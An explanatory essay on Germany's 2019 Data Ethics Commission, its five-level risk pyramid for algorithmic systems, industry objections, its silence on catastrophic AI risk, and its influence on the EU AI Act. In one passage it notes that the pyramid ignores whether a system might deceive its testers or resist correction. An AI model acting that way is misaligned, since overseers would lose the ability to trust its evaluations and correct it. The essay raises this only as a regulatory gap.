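# Germany's 2019 Data Ethics Commission, its five-level risk pyramid and catastrophic AI risk

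## The 2019 Opinion and how its five-level pyramid works

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a panel of 16 experts that advised Germany's Federal Government on data and algorithms in 2018 and 2019. On 23 October 2019 it delivered its 240-page report, the Opinion (*Gutachten*), with 75 recommendations. Its central proposal for software was a five-level pyramid that ranked systems by "criticality", the Commission's term for how much harm a system could do. The rules became stricter with each level, from no special rules at the bottom to a ban at the top.

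Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Anyone who ranks systems by their potential for harm has to decide whether to include harm of that size and how to judge it. Whether and how the German proposal covers such harm depends on what the Commission meant by "system", "harm" and "likelihood", and on what each level would have required people to do.

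### The Commission and its mandate

The Federal Government set up the Commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it one year to produce ethical guidelines and specific recommendations that would protect individuals, preserve social cohesion and promote prosperity. The government also sent it questions grouped under algorithm-based decisions, AI and data. The co-spokespersons were Professors Christiane Wendehorst, a civil lawyer at the University of Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist at the University of Cologne. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission holds public round table* (2019) lists the members' fields as medicine, law, computer science, statistics, economics, theology, ethics and journalism. Several members also represented large interests, including the president of the Federation of German Industries, the head of the federation of consumer organisations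 (vzbv) and the federal data protection commissioner.

Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner for the state of Schleswig-Holstein, was also a member and described the Commission's work in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a German journal on computing and society. Despite the Commission's name, few members had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers outnumbered every other discipline, which Hansen thought suited the assignment, and far fewer members worked mainly in information technology. All members adopted the recommendations by consensus, so industry and consumer representatives endorsed the same pyramid. The text they agreed on draws largely on legal concepts: protected rights, disclosure duties and supervisory powers.

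### Why "algorithmic systems" and not AI

The government had asked specifically about AI, but the Data Ethics Commission replied that AI is only one kind of algorithmic system and that other kinds raise much the same ethical and legal questions. A lender can reject an applicant using a hand-written scoring formula just as it can using a neural network, and a rule that covered only neural networks would leave out the formula. The Commission therefore made algorithmic systems its unit of regulation and defined them broadly. Recommendation 36 asked regulators to look at the "sociotechnical system as a whole", meaning the software and all the people involved, from the choice of training data through to use in a particular setting and later correction.

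Hansen gives the example of a spam filter in FIfF-Kommunikation. Most people don't know how theirs works, but that is no reason to give it up, because an organisation can make sure no message gets lost, for instance by moving suspect mail to a folder that somebody checks regularly. The folder reduces the risk without changing the algorithm, and the Commission wanted to regulate the risk.

The standard for judging these systems came from existing law. The Data Ethics Commission held that digital technology had not changed the basic values and rights in the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though it did require people to reassert them and balance them afresh. It named seven principles:

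- Human dignity, which rules out total digital monitoring of a person, or humiliating someone through deception, manipulation or exclusion.
- Self-determination, including control over information about oneself.
- Privacy, as a protection of freedom and personal identity.
- Security, which covers physical and emotional safety, the environment, and the resilience of systems to attack and misuse.
- Democracy, with manipulation and radicalisation as the threats.
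- Justice and solidarity, in view of the power that data and technology concentrate in few hands.
- Sustainability, in its economic, ecological and social senses.

The Commission used "human-centred" to mean that designers should prioritise the rights, basic needs, well-being and skills of the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. It insisted that ethical principles cannot replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature ought to decide. It also warned that overly rigid laws could stifle innovation.

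The Commission also classified decisions by how far a system displaces human judgment. When a bank uses software to assess loan applicants, for example, the decision is *algorithm-based* if a loan officer treats the software's score as one piece of information and then decides. It is *algorithm-driven* if the officer still signs but the score leaves little real room for judgment, and *algorithm-determined* if the software rejects the applicant and no person looks at the case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is aimed at fully automated decisions. The Commission considered that too narrow. A score that an official almost never overrules can affect people nearly as much as an automated decision, and in recommendation 52 the Commission asked for additional safeguards for systems that leave a human nominally in charge.

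### The criticality test

The assessor determines a system's level by asking how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* describes the model as based on a classical risk assessment, which is accurate for these two questions. Most of the model's substance is in the factors the Data Ethics Commission listed under each question.

To judge severity, the assessor first considers which right is at stake. The Commission's examples are privacy, life and physical integrity, and the prohibition of discrimination. The assessor then considers how badly each individual would suffer (including losses that are hard to express in money), how many individuals would be affected, and the total harm to them. The final factor is the harm to society as a whole, which in the Commission's view may go "well beyond a straightforward summation" of what individuals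 suffer. This allows the assessor to take account of damage to an election, for example, even if no single voter could point to a loss.

The likelihood of harm depends on the part the algorithm plays in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. An algorithm-determined decision is rated more likely to cause harm than an algorithm-based one because no person can catch an error before it takes effect. Reversibility looks slightly out of place in this list, since whether a harm is permanent seems to affect its severity. Presumably the Commission reasoned that people often catch and undo a reversible decision before it does damage.

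Both severity and likelihood can also depend on who runs the system. A company with market power can do more harm with the same software than a company whose customers can easily leave. Because the state has a duty to preserve fundamental rights and act as a role model, the Commission classed public use of algorithmic systems as particularly sensitive in general and asked for at least a comprehensive risk assessment (recommendation 68). A risk assessment is otherwise a Level 2 measure, so a public authority's systems would seldom have been placed at the bottom level of the pyramid.

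The Commission's executive summary contains no weights or numerical thresholds, and no rule for ranking a small chance of enormous harm against a near-certain but modest one. In recommendation 37, the Commission left it to the legislator to turn the factors into a single assessment scheme for all algorithmic systems. In *Datenethikkommission revisited*, Wendehorst (2024) again stressed that the classification should follow a list of criteria and be open to review.

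### The five levels

The levels are cumulative up to Level 4, so that a system at Level 3 faces the Level 2 measures as well.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | None beyond the general quality requirements for any product |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies, checks and audits after the system is in use, access rights for people affected |
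| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter transparency and oversight, up to a live interface for the supervisor |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Specific regulation begins at Level 2. From that level up, operators would have to tell people that an algorithmic system is in use, and to what extent. The Data Ethics Commission wanted a label at every level where someone might mistake a machine for a human in an ethically troubling way. Operators from Level 2 up would also have to publish a risk assessment that goes beyond data protection. It should cover self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, assets, ownership and discrimination. It should also report how the operator measures the quality of the data and the accuracy of the model, for example through error rates for sub-groups.

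Level 2 relies mainly on disclosure and on checks once a system is running. Level 3 adds the possibility of licensing, which lets an authority refuse a system before it has affected anyone. The Commission wrote cautiously that licensing "may be justified" (recommendation 41) and that licensing or preliminary checks for Levels 3 and 4 "would be useful" (recommendation 54).

At Level 4, operators might have to publish the factors in the calculation and their relative weights, the pool of data, and the decision-making model. Supervisors might also get "always-on" oversight through a live interface, which would let them observe the system while it operates instead of asking for files afterwards. For Level 4 systems used by the state, the Commission wanted lawmakers to consider unconditional rights of access to information, even for people whom the system does not individually affect.

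Level 5 calls for a complete or partial ban, so it needs few other regulatory measures. Hansen later used autonomous weapons as the example of this level.

In recommendation 43, the Commission proposed an EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems that would apply across all sectors. It would set general rules, graded by criticality, on the admissibility and design of systems, transparency, the rights of people affected and supervision. More specific rules for individual sectors would follow at EU and national level. The Commission thought the GDPR was not enough, because an algorithm can injure people, cost them money or discriminate against them without processing any personal data. The authorities that already oversee each sector would do most of the day-to-day supervision, with help from a new national centre of competence for algorithmic systems. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which also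 applies across sectors and has its own risk levels.

### An earlier scale with five classes

Another German proposal had sorted algorithms into five groups nine months before the Opinion. On 22 January 2019, vzbv published *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a regulatory proposal by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. It concentrated on decision systems that learn from data and affect consumers, and divided them into Classes 0 to 4. Class 0 carries no technical requirements. Class 1 requires constant monitoring by "black-box analysis", in which a tester feeds a system inputs and studies the outputs without seeing inside. In Class 2, someone also examines the goals the system pursues. Class 3 allows only systems whose workings outsiders can inspect and verify, and Class 4 allows no decision systems that learn from data.

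They also shared the Commission's view that assessing the algorithm alone is not enough. One of their cases is airline seating. A survey found that 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, against an average of 18 per cent across airlines. A study by the Royal Aeronautical Society found that in an evacuation separated families move towards each other, possibly against the flow of people to the exits, and can hold everyone up. An assessment would miss this harm unless it covered the cabin as well as the software.

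Both schemes consider potential for harm, but Krafft and Zweig plotted it against how easily a person can get a second evaluation after a wrong judgment, while the Commission considered how likely the harm was. The schemes still overlap, because the Commission also counted reversibility and market power, which both affect whether a person can get a better answer elsewhere. They also differ on live access. Krafft and Zweig wanted car insurers that price policies by monitoring customers' driving to provide an active interface for permanent checks on discrimination, although they saw no wider harm to society from such policies yet. The Commission reserved its live interface for systems with serious potential for harm.

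The proposal came before the Commission's pyramid and has a similar structure, with five steps, no requirements at the bottom and a prohibition at the top. Both also consider the whole social setting. Klaus Müller, the head of vzbv, sat on the Commission and was an obvious person to have brought the proposal to it. Direct influence is therefore plausible, but it is unproven because neither the Commission's executive summary nor Hansen's account of its work credits Krafft and Zweig, and two groups working on the same question in the same year could have reached five steps separately.

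### One pricing system at three levels

Online pricing shows how a single application can move up the risk levels. *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission aus Sicht der Datenschutzaufsicht* (Hansen, 2021) illustrates Levels 2 to 4 with a sequence of three cases: dynamic pricing, personalised pricing, and market power. It does not explicitly assign each case to a level, but the natural reading is one level per case, and the Commission's criteria give reasons for each step.

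A shop whose software raises and lowers prices with supply and demand, but shows all customers the same price at any given moment, belongs at Level 2. According to the response from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, the Opinion says such pricing usually has a low potential for harm that still crosses the threshold of relevance, for instance because it may conceal discrimination. Software that learns to charge more at certain hours or in certain districts could burden one group more than another without anybody intending it.

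If the software instead sets each customer's price using data about that customer, the case moves up the pyramid because of the significance of the rights affected. Privacy is now at stake because the price depends on a personal profile, and discrimination becomes a more direct danger because the system treats individuals differently by design. The harm to each person may also grow if the software identifies customers who will accept a high price. On this reading, the shop has reached Level 3, where an authority might have to approve the system before it goes live.

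Finally, suppose that the shop dominates its market. Even if the software stays the same, the operator's market power moves the case up to Level 4. The Commission listed market power as a factor in both severity and likelihood. More people are exposed, and a customer who gets a bad price has nowhere else to go. Krafft and Zweig had made a similar point about the driving-based insurance policies, which were tolerable while drivers could still choose an ordinary policy. If that changed, the new assessment might even justify a ban. At Level 4, the shop might have to publish its pricing factors and their weights, and perhaps a supervisor would be connected to the system in real time.

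Hansen chose two examples for Level 1, a drinks machine that exchanges goods for money and a "controlled" spam filter. If the drinks machine fails, somebody loses a coin. The word "controlled" matters because a user who checks the spam folder can reverse an error in a minute. If a filter silently deleted job offers or court letters, its errors would be harder to reverse, and it might not stay at Level 1.

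### Bitkom's objection

In its 46-page *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK*, dated 2 April 2020, Bitkom accused the Commission of treating algorithms as risky in themselves. It argued that Germany would not build trust in digital products if even the algorithm in a drinks machine was assigned a potential for harm. It also asked whether, if a drinks machine was the yardstick for harmless software, everything more dangerous would need supervision. Bitkom claimed that under the Commission's definitions even the simplest applications, such as washing machines and vending machines, would no longer count as free of risk and would therefore need regulation.

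That last claim is wrong. Level 1 is for applications with "zero or negligible" potential for harm, and in recommendation 39 the Data Ethics Commission called special oversight of them unnecessary. The maker of a drinks machine would have had to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to any product, with or without an algorithm. Bitkom acknowledged that the Commission foresaw a large area of applications with little or no potential for harm, and Wendehorst was still pointing to this "large green area" in 2024. Bitkom was also wrong to suspect that the model ignored how likely harm is, but the mistake is understandable because the recommendations on the individual levels refer only to "potential for harm".

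Bitkom's other arguments were stronger than its drinks machine example. Companies start to face regulatory costs at Level 2, which already includes ordinary supply-and-demand pricing. Bitkom warned that serious risk assessments are expensive and that the burden falls hardest on small firms and start-ups. It asked how to distinguish "some" potential for harm from "regular or significant" or "serious" potential, who would classify systems, and what criteria would place a system at Level 5. The Commission had left much of this to the legislator, so these questions had no firm answers in April 2020. Bitkom also wanted systems compared with humans making the same decisions, including how often the humans would be wrong and how much harm would follow. The criteria in the executive summary include no such comparison.

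Bitkom's own model had three tiers. Lawmakers would expressly permit generally uncritical scenarios and prohibit generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Everything in between would be allowed if the operator took adequate technical and organisational precautions, and would be treated like the uncritical cases if it was covered by a sector-specific code of conduct. Bitkom thus accepted free use at one end of the pyramid and prohibition at the other, but objected to the middle, where the Commission wanted published assessments, official approval and live supervision.

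Another objection was to the idea of levels itself. Bitkom doubted that anyone could usefully classify an algorithm in advance, because developers often write one for a particular purpose, adapt it for another and then combine it with other software in an entirely new context. The Commission's proposal addresses this by classifying a system in its setting, so that a new use would call for a new assessment, which works as long as somebody can say what the system is for.

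## Whether catastrophic risk had a place in the 2019 Opinion

The English executive summary of the Opinion contains all 75 recommendations, and none of them deals with catastrophic AI risk. The 31-page summary does not refer to strong AI (machine intelligence comparable to a human's), superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), existential risk, loss of control or autonomous weapons. Nor does it use the words "catastrophe", "extinction" or "military". Most of the few passages that seem related to these subjects are about something else.

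| Search term | Nearest passage in the executive summary |
|---|---|
| Strong AI, superintelligence | "High-autonomy" systems, which the Commission did not want to recognise as legal persons (recommendation 73) |
| Loss of control | A principle that users should be able to explain and control their systems |
| Existential risk | Harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms; logs for software that may cause "lasting harm" (recommendation 50) |
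| Autonomous weapons | An "autonomous" system that checks bank customers' creditworthiness (recommendation 74) |

The summary comes closest to discussing advanced AI in its passage on legal personality. Some people had proposed that a highly autonomous system should itself be liable for damage, as an "electronic person". The Data Ethics Commission called this ethically indefensible if it rested on an equivalence between human and machine, and thought it solved nothing if it only meant a new type of company. The Commission was concerned with who pays for damage, and assumed that some person or firm would be running the system. It also held that technology should serve humans and not the reverse. Anyone worried about loss of human control would agree, but the Commission treated this principle as incontrovertible and did not discuss how people might fail to keep technology serving them.

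The summary may leave out a remark about strong AI that appears in the full Opinion, where it would fit in the chapter on technical foundations. *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, quotes the full text's definition of AI as a collective term for technologies, and their applications, that use digital methods on potentially very large and varied data sets. This definition is broad enough to include much more capable systems than those of 2019. If the full text does discuss such systems, the discussion did not lead to a recommendation.

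### Autonomous weapons at Level 5

The summary gives no example of a system at Level 5, the level for bans. *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019), a Fortune article published the day after the Opinion, gives "killer robots" as an example. *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (Hansen, 2021) gives autonomous weapon systems. Meyer had interviewed Hansen for the article, so the two sources may not be independent, though both could also have taken the example from the full Opinion.

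An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its users deliberately give up control over individual attacks, but they still decide where to send the weapon and what kind of target it should look for, and they can call it back if it works as designed. Loss of human control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not anyone intended this. It could happen with software that has no weapons, and a drone can kill the wrong people while its commanders remain in charge of everything else. The two dangers would overlap if armed machines on opposing sides reacted to each other faster than any commander could intervene.

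Much of the German debate about autonomous weapons was about responsibility. FIfF, the computing association that publishes FIfF-Kommunikation, opened its 2019 conference by asking who is to blame when an autonomous system makes a mistake. Responsibility for an ordinary weapon can be traced to the person who pressed the button and the person who gave the order, but for an autonomous one it might lie with the programmer, the designer, the maintenance technician or the company's management. The term "human control" had no settled meaning either. Dahlmann and Dickow, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), argued that the Federal Government should first define it if it wanted to live up to its aim of outlawing lethal autonomous weapons internationally.

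Those negotiations took place under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, which makes autonomous weapons a slightly awkward example for Level 5. The Commission wanted to put its pyramid into an EU regulation, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the proposed regulation might never have applied to such weapons. The example may still illustrate how dangerous a system had to be to deserve a ban.

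The limits the Commission spelled out in the summary concern rights and democracy. It recommended using algorithmic systems for peripheral tasks at most in law-making and the courts (recommendation 69). It also called for action against "ethically indefensible" uses of data, including total surveillance, addictive design and undemocratic ways of influencing elections (recommendation 1).

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

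Members of the Data Ethics Commission did use the phrase "loss of control", but in another sense. Wendehorst's 2021 slides, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the risks of AI into two groups. Safety risks were death, injury and property damage from unsafe products and activities. Fundamental rights risks were discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and "loss of control", caused by "inappropriate decisions & exercise of power based on AI".

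In this sense, the person who loses control is, for example, a loan applicant who cannot influence or contest a score. The bank still controls its software, and the applicant's problem is that the software does exactly what the bank wants. The same concern appears in the Commission's other work. Its public conference in February 2019 was about self-determination and determination by others in the age of AI, and recommendation 21 supported data management services that would help people take control of their personal data.

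Loss of human control over AI fits neither of Wendehorst's groups well. The deaths it caused would belong under safety, but the AI would resist repair, unlike a car with faulty brakes. Its power over people would belong under fundamental rights, except that no human institution would be exercising that power. A German policy paper from this period that warns of *Kontrollverlust* ("loss of control") may therefore have nothing to do with runaway AI.

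Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, later proposed making human control part of the criticality test. It suggested judging a system by how far it endangers human life or other protected goods, such as the environment, and by how much freedom of action people keep, for example to switch off certain functions. Criticality rises as the possible harm grows and the freedom of action shrinks, so a system that nobody could switch off would rate as more critical. But the proposal dealt with the choices open to individual users, not with society's ability to stop an AI system.

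### How the pyramid would have handled a catastrophe

A scheme can cover dangers its designers never discussed, so lawmakers might have been able to use the pyramid against catastrophic risk even though the Opinion does not mention it.

The Opinion's factors for judging severity could have covered catastrophic risk, because they include harm to society as a whole and have no upper limit. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic would get the worst rating on every factor. The wording does not exclude such harm, although the Commission probably had milder damage in mind, since its principle on core societal values mentions the democratic process, competition, the future of work and digital sovereignty.

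Level 5 is similarly open, since a legislator who concluded that nobody could control a certain kind of AI could ban it completely or in part without inventing a new instrument. But somebody would have to recognise the system as untenable before it did the damage, and the summary has no separate criteria for this level.

The unit of assessment is a more serious obstacle. The Commission classified applications in their settings, and Plattform Lernende Systeme likewise understood criticality as a measure of the dangers of using an AI system in a specific context. Unlike a pricing tool, a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan a chemical synthesis has thousands of such contexts. An assessor who took these one at a time might place most at Level 2 and never consider how the model could help someone cause mass harm, or what it might do without instruction.

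This objection is only partly right, because recommendation 36 extends the assessment back to the development phase. But assessors would still be judging an application, and a model in training that has no application yet would not clearly fall into any of the five risk levels.

An assessor can apply the Commission's test to a system with no track record, and to harms that have never happened, because the test relies on features such as the algorithm's role in the decision and whether the effects are reversible, rather than on accident statistics. A highly autonomous system whose actions were irreversible would rate as dangerous. The Commission's list of factors does not include whether a system might deceive its testers or resist correction, which would matter a great deal for loss of human control.

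The larger problem is how to combine likelihood with severity. Suppose an assessor thinks a system has a one in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 80,000 expected deaths, which would surely justify the strictest treatment. A second assessor who disregards outcomes that improbable would find no catastrophic risk to regulate. Both considered likelihood and severity, as the Commission asked, and the summary provides no way to choose between them.

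Most of the duties fall on the operator of a system in use. Besides the labels and risk assessments, operators of critical systems would have to appoint a contact person for the authorities (recommendation 61). Licensing at Levels 3 and 4 would come before a system enters use, but too late to prevent harm during training or internal testing. The live interface at Level 4 would let a supervisor watch a dangerous system, but the summary does not mention a power to stop the system through it.

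The Commission was, however, willing to regulate earlier stages of development when privacy was at stake. It wanted binding design requirements for manufacturers (recommendation 13) and incentives that extended to the training of algorithmic systems (recommendation 14). It also wanted records that would let supervisors understand a model's optimisation goals (recommendation 50). A laboratory that used its own model for its own research would arguably count as an operator. Lawmakers could have drawn on all this to write rules for dangerous AI development, but they would have had to decide for themselves what would trigger those rules, because the pyramid's duties start with an application and its use.

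### Why the subject is missing

Neither Hansen nor Wendehorst addressed the omission directly when describing the Commission's work, so any explanation involves some guesswork.

The government's questions are one possible reason the Opinion has no page on strong AI. According to *Data Ethics Commission*, the interior ministry's page on the project, they "define the parameters" of the report. The ministry also asked what ethical limits apply to algorithmic forecasting and decision-making systems and other data-driven business models, which suggests a focus on matters like credit scores rather than superintelligence. But AI was one of the government's three headings, and the ministry described the Commission as working "on its own authority". Hansen summed up the result as the mandate "and more". Since the Commission could tell the government to think about algorithmic systems instead of AI,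 it could also have added a page on strong AI.

That change of category may explain more than the questions do. After the Commission decided that AI raises much the same problems as other algorithmic systems, it had no obvious place for a danger that only very capable AI would pose.

The deadline mattered somewhat. The Commission began work on 4 September 2018 and delivered its Opinion less than 14 months later. Its members were unpaid, had other jobs and met every month for at least two days. In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen called the short start-up phase a challenge, because people from different disciplines can mean quite different things by the same word. Still, the Commission evidently had some room for side issues. It chose to cover digital inheritance, including who may read a dead person's messages (recommendation 8), but not catastrophic risk.

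The members' working method is probably more important than the time they had. Hansen recalled that they agreed quickly on abstract principles, then used scenarios on jointly chosen topics to find out where they differed. This method favours systems whose users and victims are easy to picture. The need for consensus may have had a similar effect, since it is hard for industry, consumer advocates and regulators to agree on wording about a disputed long-term danger. There is no evidence that any member proposed such wording and was overruled.

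The AI of 2019 also made catastrophic risk look remote. At the FIfF conference that year, Hügel said that machines had long overtaken humans at chess and Go but doubted whether machine intelligence analogous to human intelligence was possible at all. The conference's opening included the claim that a machine always does what its programmers specify, however complex the program. Anyone who believes this will ask which human is responsible and see little reason to worry about losing control of the machine.

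Outside critics did not press the Commission on catastrophic risk either. In the reactions Meyer collected, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, thought the proposals would frighten businesses away from AI, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked how anyone would sort thousands of existing systems into levels. Bitkom worried in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that bureaucracy could defeat the government's own strategy for promoting AI.

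The Commission may also have left out superintelligence deliberately. Wendehorst wanted to "de-mystify" the technology and dispel popular misconceptions that owe more to science fiction than to science. This is the most direct evidence of an attitude that would exclude superintelligence, but the slides it comes from were made two years after the Opinion and do not identify the misconceptions. Wendehorst may have meant killer computers, or only the belief that AI is something special that needs its own law. The second reading fits the rest of the slide, which is about why the definition of AI matters less than people think.

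### Two papers that did raise the risk

Catastrophic AI risk had already been discussed in German by 2019. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a 17-page discussion paper for the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus (Effective Altruism Foundation), covered the risks of existing AI and unemployment from automation, as well as general intelligence, superintelligence and artificial consciousness. The paper argued for taking risks very seriously even if their probability was low. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz was one of its six authors.

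The Federation of German Scientists (VDW) went further in 2018, the year the Commission started work. Its *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* responded to voluntary principles that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published in 2017. VDW argued that if the world did no more than follow those principles, it would be accepting a risk as important as other threats to humanity. VDW compared the risk to that of nuclear weapons. States try to prevent the use of even small nuclear weapons because escalation could end in humanity's self-destruction. Since states cannot count on mutual trust, they rely on being able to check on one another and on the threat of mutual destruction.

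These papers weaken the excuse that the AI of the time made catastrophic risk unthinkable, since they were written when the technology was at the same stage or an earlier one. They do not show that the Commission knew the argument and rejected it. The executive summary cites no literature, so it does not indicate what the members had read.

The two papers also addressed how to weigh likelihood against severity, which the pyramid left open. VDW wrote that for comparable threats people already accept the logic of "unconditional preventive security", which would mean acting without first settling how likely the disaster is. The 2015 paper took a milder position that would have fitted the Commission's scheme. Likelihood would stay in the test, but a low figure would not cancel an enormous harm. Recommendation 37 left the assessment scheme to the legislator, who could have included such a rule.

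## From the German pyramid to the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2026

The Data Ethics Commission had left the details of its pyramid to lawmakers and wanted an EU regulation, so it most needed to convince the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Meyer, writing in Fortune (2019) the day after the Opinion came out, thought it would probably succeed because German privacy rules had already influenced the GDPR. Eighteen months later, the European Commission proposed an AI law with a ban at the top level, no new duties at the bottom and graded rules in between. The proposal clearly resembles the German pyramid, but documents prove only part of the influence this suggests.

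### The White Paper's two classes

The European Commission set out its plans on 19 February 2020 in a White Paper, *On Artificial Intelligence – A European approach to excellence and trust*. The paper accurately described the German five-level scheme in one sentence, alongside a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system. It presented all three as evidence that member states had begun to take separate approaches, which might fragment the internal market. The European Commission therefore knew of the pyramid by then, but nothing in the passage suggests that it saw the pyramid as a model.

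Its own scheme had two classes. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was likely to create such risks. Hospital appointment software would not meet the second condition, because a flaw in it would rarely do serious harm. A few uses would be high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). Only high-risk applications would face the new mandatory requirements, while all others would stay under existing law.

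The European Commission justified this as a way to spare companies, especially small ones, a disproportionate burden and to let them see easily whether the rules applied. Those are good reasons for a threshold, but they do not rule out five levels if the duties on the lower ones are light. The White Paper's discussion of scope does not address the German alternative. Perhaps the drafters thought that companies could dispute every extra boundary, as Bitkom did when it asked how "some" potential for harm differs from "significant" potential.

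AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, a comment on an early version of the White Paper, described its risk categories as in line with the German proposals, though it called the definition of high risk slightly tautological. Both schemes sorted systems by risk, but the White Paper had a single threshold where the German scheme had four, and it had no class for banned systems.

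Loss of human control over AI played no part in choosing the two classes. The European Commission assumed that developers largely define and constrain how an AI product behaves, and that humans "determine and programme the goals" it pursues. One of its examples of human oversight was a stop button in a driverless car.

### The German government's reply

The German federal government responded to the White Paper later in 2020. It supported a risk-based approach but wanted more than two levels, and asked the European Commission to develop the scheme with the member states. Because the White Paper acknowledged gaps in existing law, the government doubted that existing law would be enough for every system below the high-risk threshold. It also argued that the two-part test was probably too narrow, since the White Paper had to add recruitment and biometric identification as exceptions.

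The government wanted the levels to reflect the size and likelihood of harm, with no specific controls on harmless applications. It suggested examining bans on certain applications, detailed rights for affected people, and a register of high-risk systems with compulsory incident reporting.

The passage on classification does not name the Data Ethics Commission, but it uses the Commission's term *Schädigungspotenzial* (potential for harm) and the same two criteria, severity and likelihood. The government had ordered the Opinion and received it less than a year before, so the Opinion very likely influenced the passage. However, the government did not keep the number of levels at five.

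Some remarks in the reply also bear on catastrophic risk, although the German government was writing about ordinary requirements for individual products. The White Paper had suggested that training data should cover all scenarios relevant to avoiding danger. The government objected that people can only plan for recognisable and realistic risks. It also preferred realistic scenarios for robustness tests, but wanted to leave room for theoretical ones that might show that an AI system should not be used at all. It thought a human should be able to disable a system, or change how it works, at any time, which comes close to a rule against loss of human control. But it wanted the EU to consider exemptions for research and development, where a dangerous model would first exist.

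Wendehorst, a co-chair of the Data Ethics Commission, took part in the consultation personally. She and Schneider addressed *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper* to the European Commission as legal scholars.

### The 2021 proposal and the Act as adopted

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with four risk classes instead of the earlier two. The proposal would ban a few practices as an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems would need risk management, suitable data, documentation, logging, human oversight and an assessment of whether they met the rules. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems would have no new duties.

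The German government had asked for more than two risk levels and had suggested examining bans. This is consistent with the pyramid having reached the AI Act through the German government, but Germany was one of many respondents, and the sequence of events alone cannot show whose arguments influenced the Act.

Wendehorst compared the proposal with the Opinion in 2021 and found that it reflected many of the Data Ethics Commission's points, including the structure of the regulation, the broad notion of AI, the risk-based approach and the role of sectoral authorities. But she cautioned that the similar pyramid, with similar colours, should not distract from "very important differences". She was assessing the proposal, which the Parliament and the member states changed before adopting it in 2024.

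| | Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | Four | Four, in the usual description |
| Who classifies | Lawmakers design one scheme for assessing all systems | Lawmakers list uses; providers check their systems against the list | The same, but providers may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk |
| Basis | Criteria for severity and likelihood | Mainly fixed lists | Fixed lists with more exceptions |
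| Check before use | Official approval possible from Level 3 | Mostly internal; outside assessment for some biometric systems and for products that already need it | Largely unchanged |
| Affected people | Individual explanations in certain areas; legal action by competitors and consumer organisations | No right to an explanation | Explanations of some decisions; complaints to authorities |
| Bans | Systems with untenable potential for harm | Four practices | Eight practices |

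The method of classification matters more than the number of levels. Under the German scheme, an assessor would judge how likely and how severe the harm from a system was. For the AI Act, lawmakers made that judgement in advance and listed the results. For example, an online shop that sets each customer's price from a personal profile would plausibly fall into Level 3 under the Data Ethics Commission's criteria, where it might need a licence. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and, since the final version, the pricing of life and health insurance, but not personalised prices in a shop.

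Lists make it easier for companies to know which rules apply to them, but they omit whatever the drafters overlooked. Article 7 of the AI Act partly corrects for this by letting the European Commission add high-risk uses after considering, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it is reversible and whether a human can override the system. Most of these criteria also appear in the Opinion. But additions must fall within the areas already on the list, such as employment, education and law enforcement, so covering a danger outside those areas requires a new law.

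The difference over outside assessment changed least. Wendehorst had questioned whether such assessment should be required only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under other laws. The final Act still lets providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own systems. The Data Ethics Commission had thought that licensing systems beforehand might be justified. Under the Act, authorities do not license these systems beforehand, though they can intervene later.

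The final Act narrowed the gap in individual rights. In 2021 Wendehorst objected that a system had to be explainable only to the business using it, and that the person affected had no rights. Article 86 now lets people subject to certain high-risk decisions ask for a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions. These rights are still narrower than those in the Opinion, because the right to an explanation applies only to uses on the Act's high-risk list.

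Lawmakers also addressed several of Wendehorst's questions about the bans. She had asked why the ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities when powerful online platforms could do the same, and the final version covers private companies too. She had also asked why manipulation counted only if it caused physical or psychological harm. The final text refers to "significant harm", which can be financial. Emotion recognition, which had only transparency duties in many settings, became a high-risk use, and the Act bans it at work and in schools except for medical and safety purposes. Live facial recognition by the police is still banned with exceptions, an arrangement Wendehorst had described as closer to heavy regulation than to prohibition.

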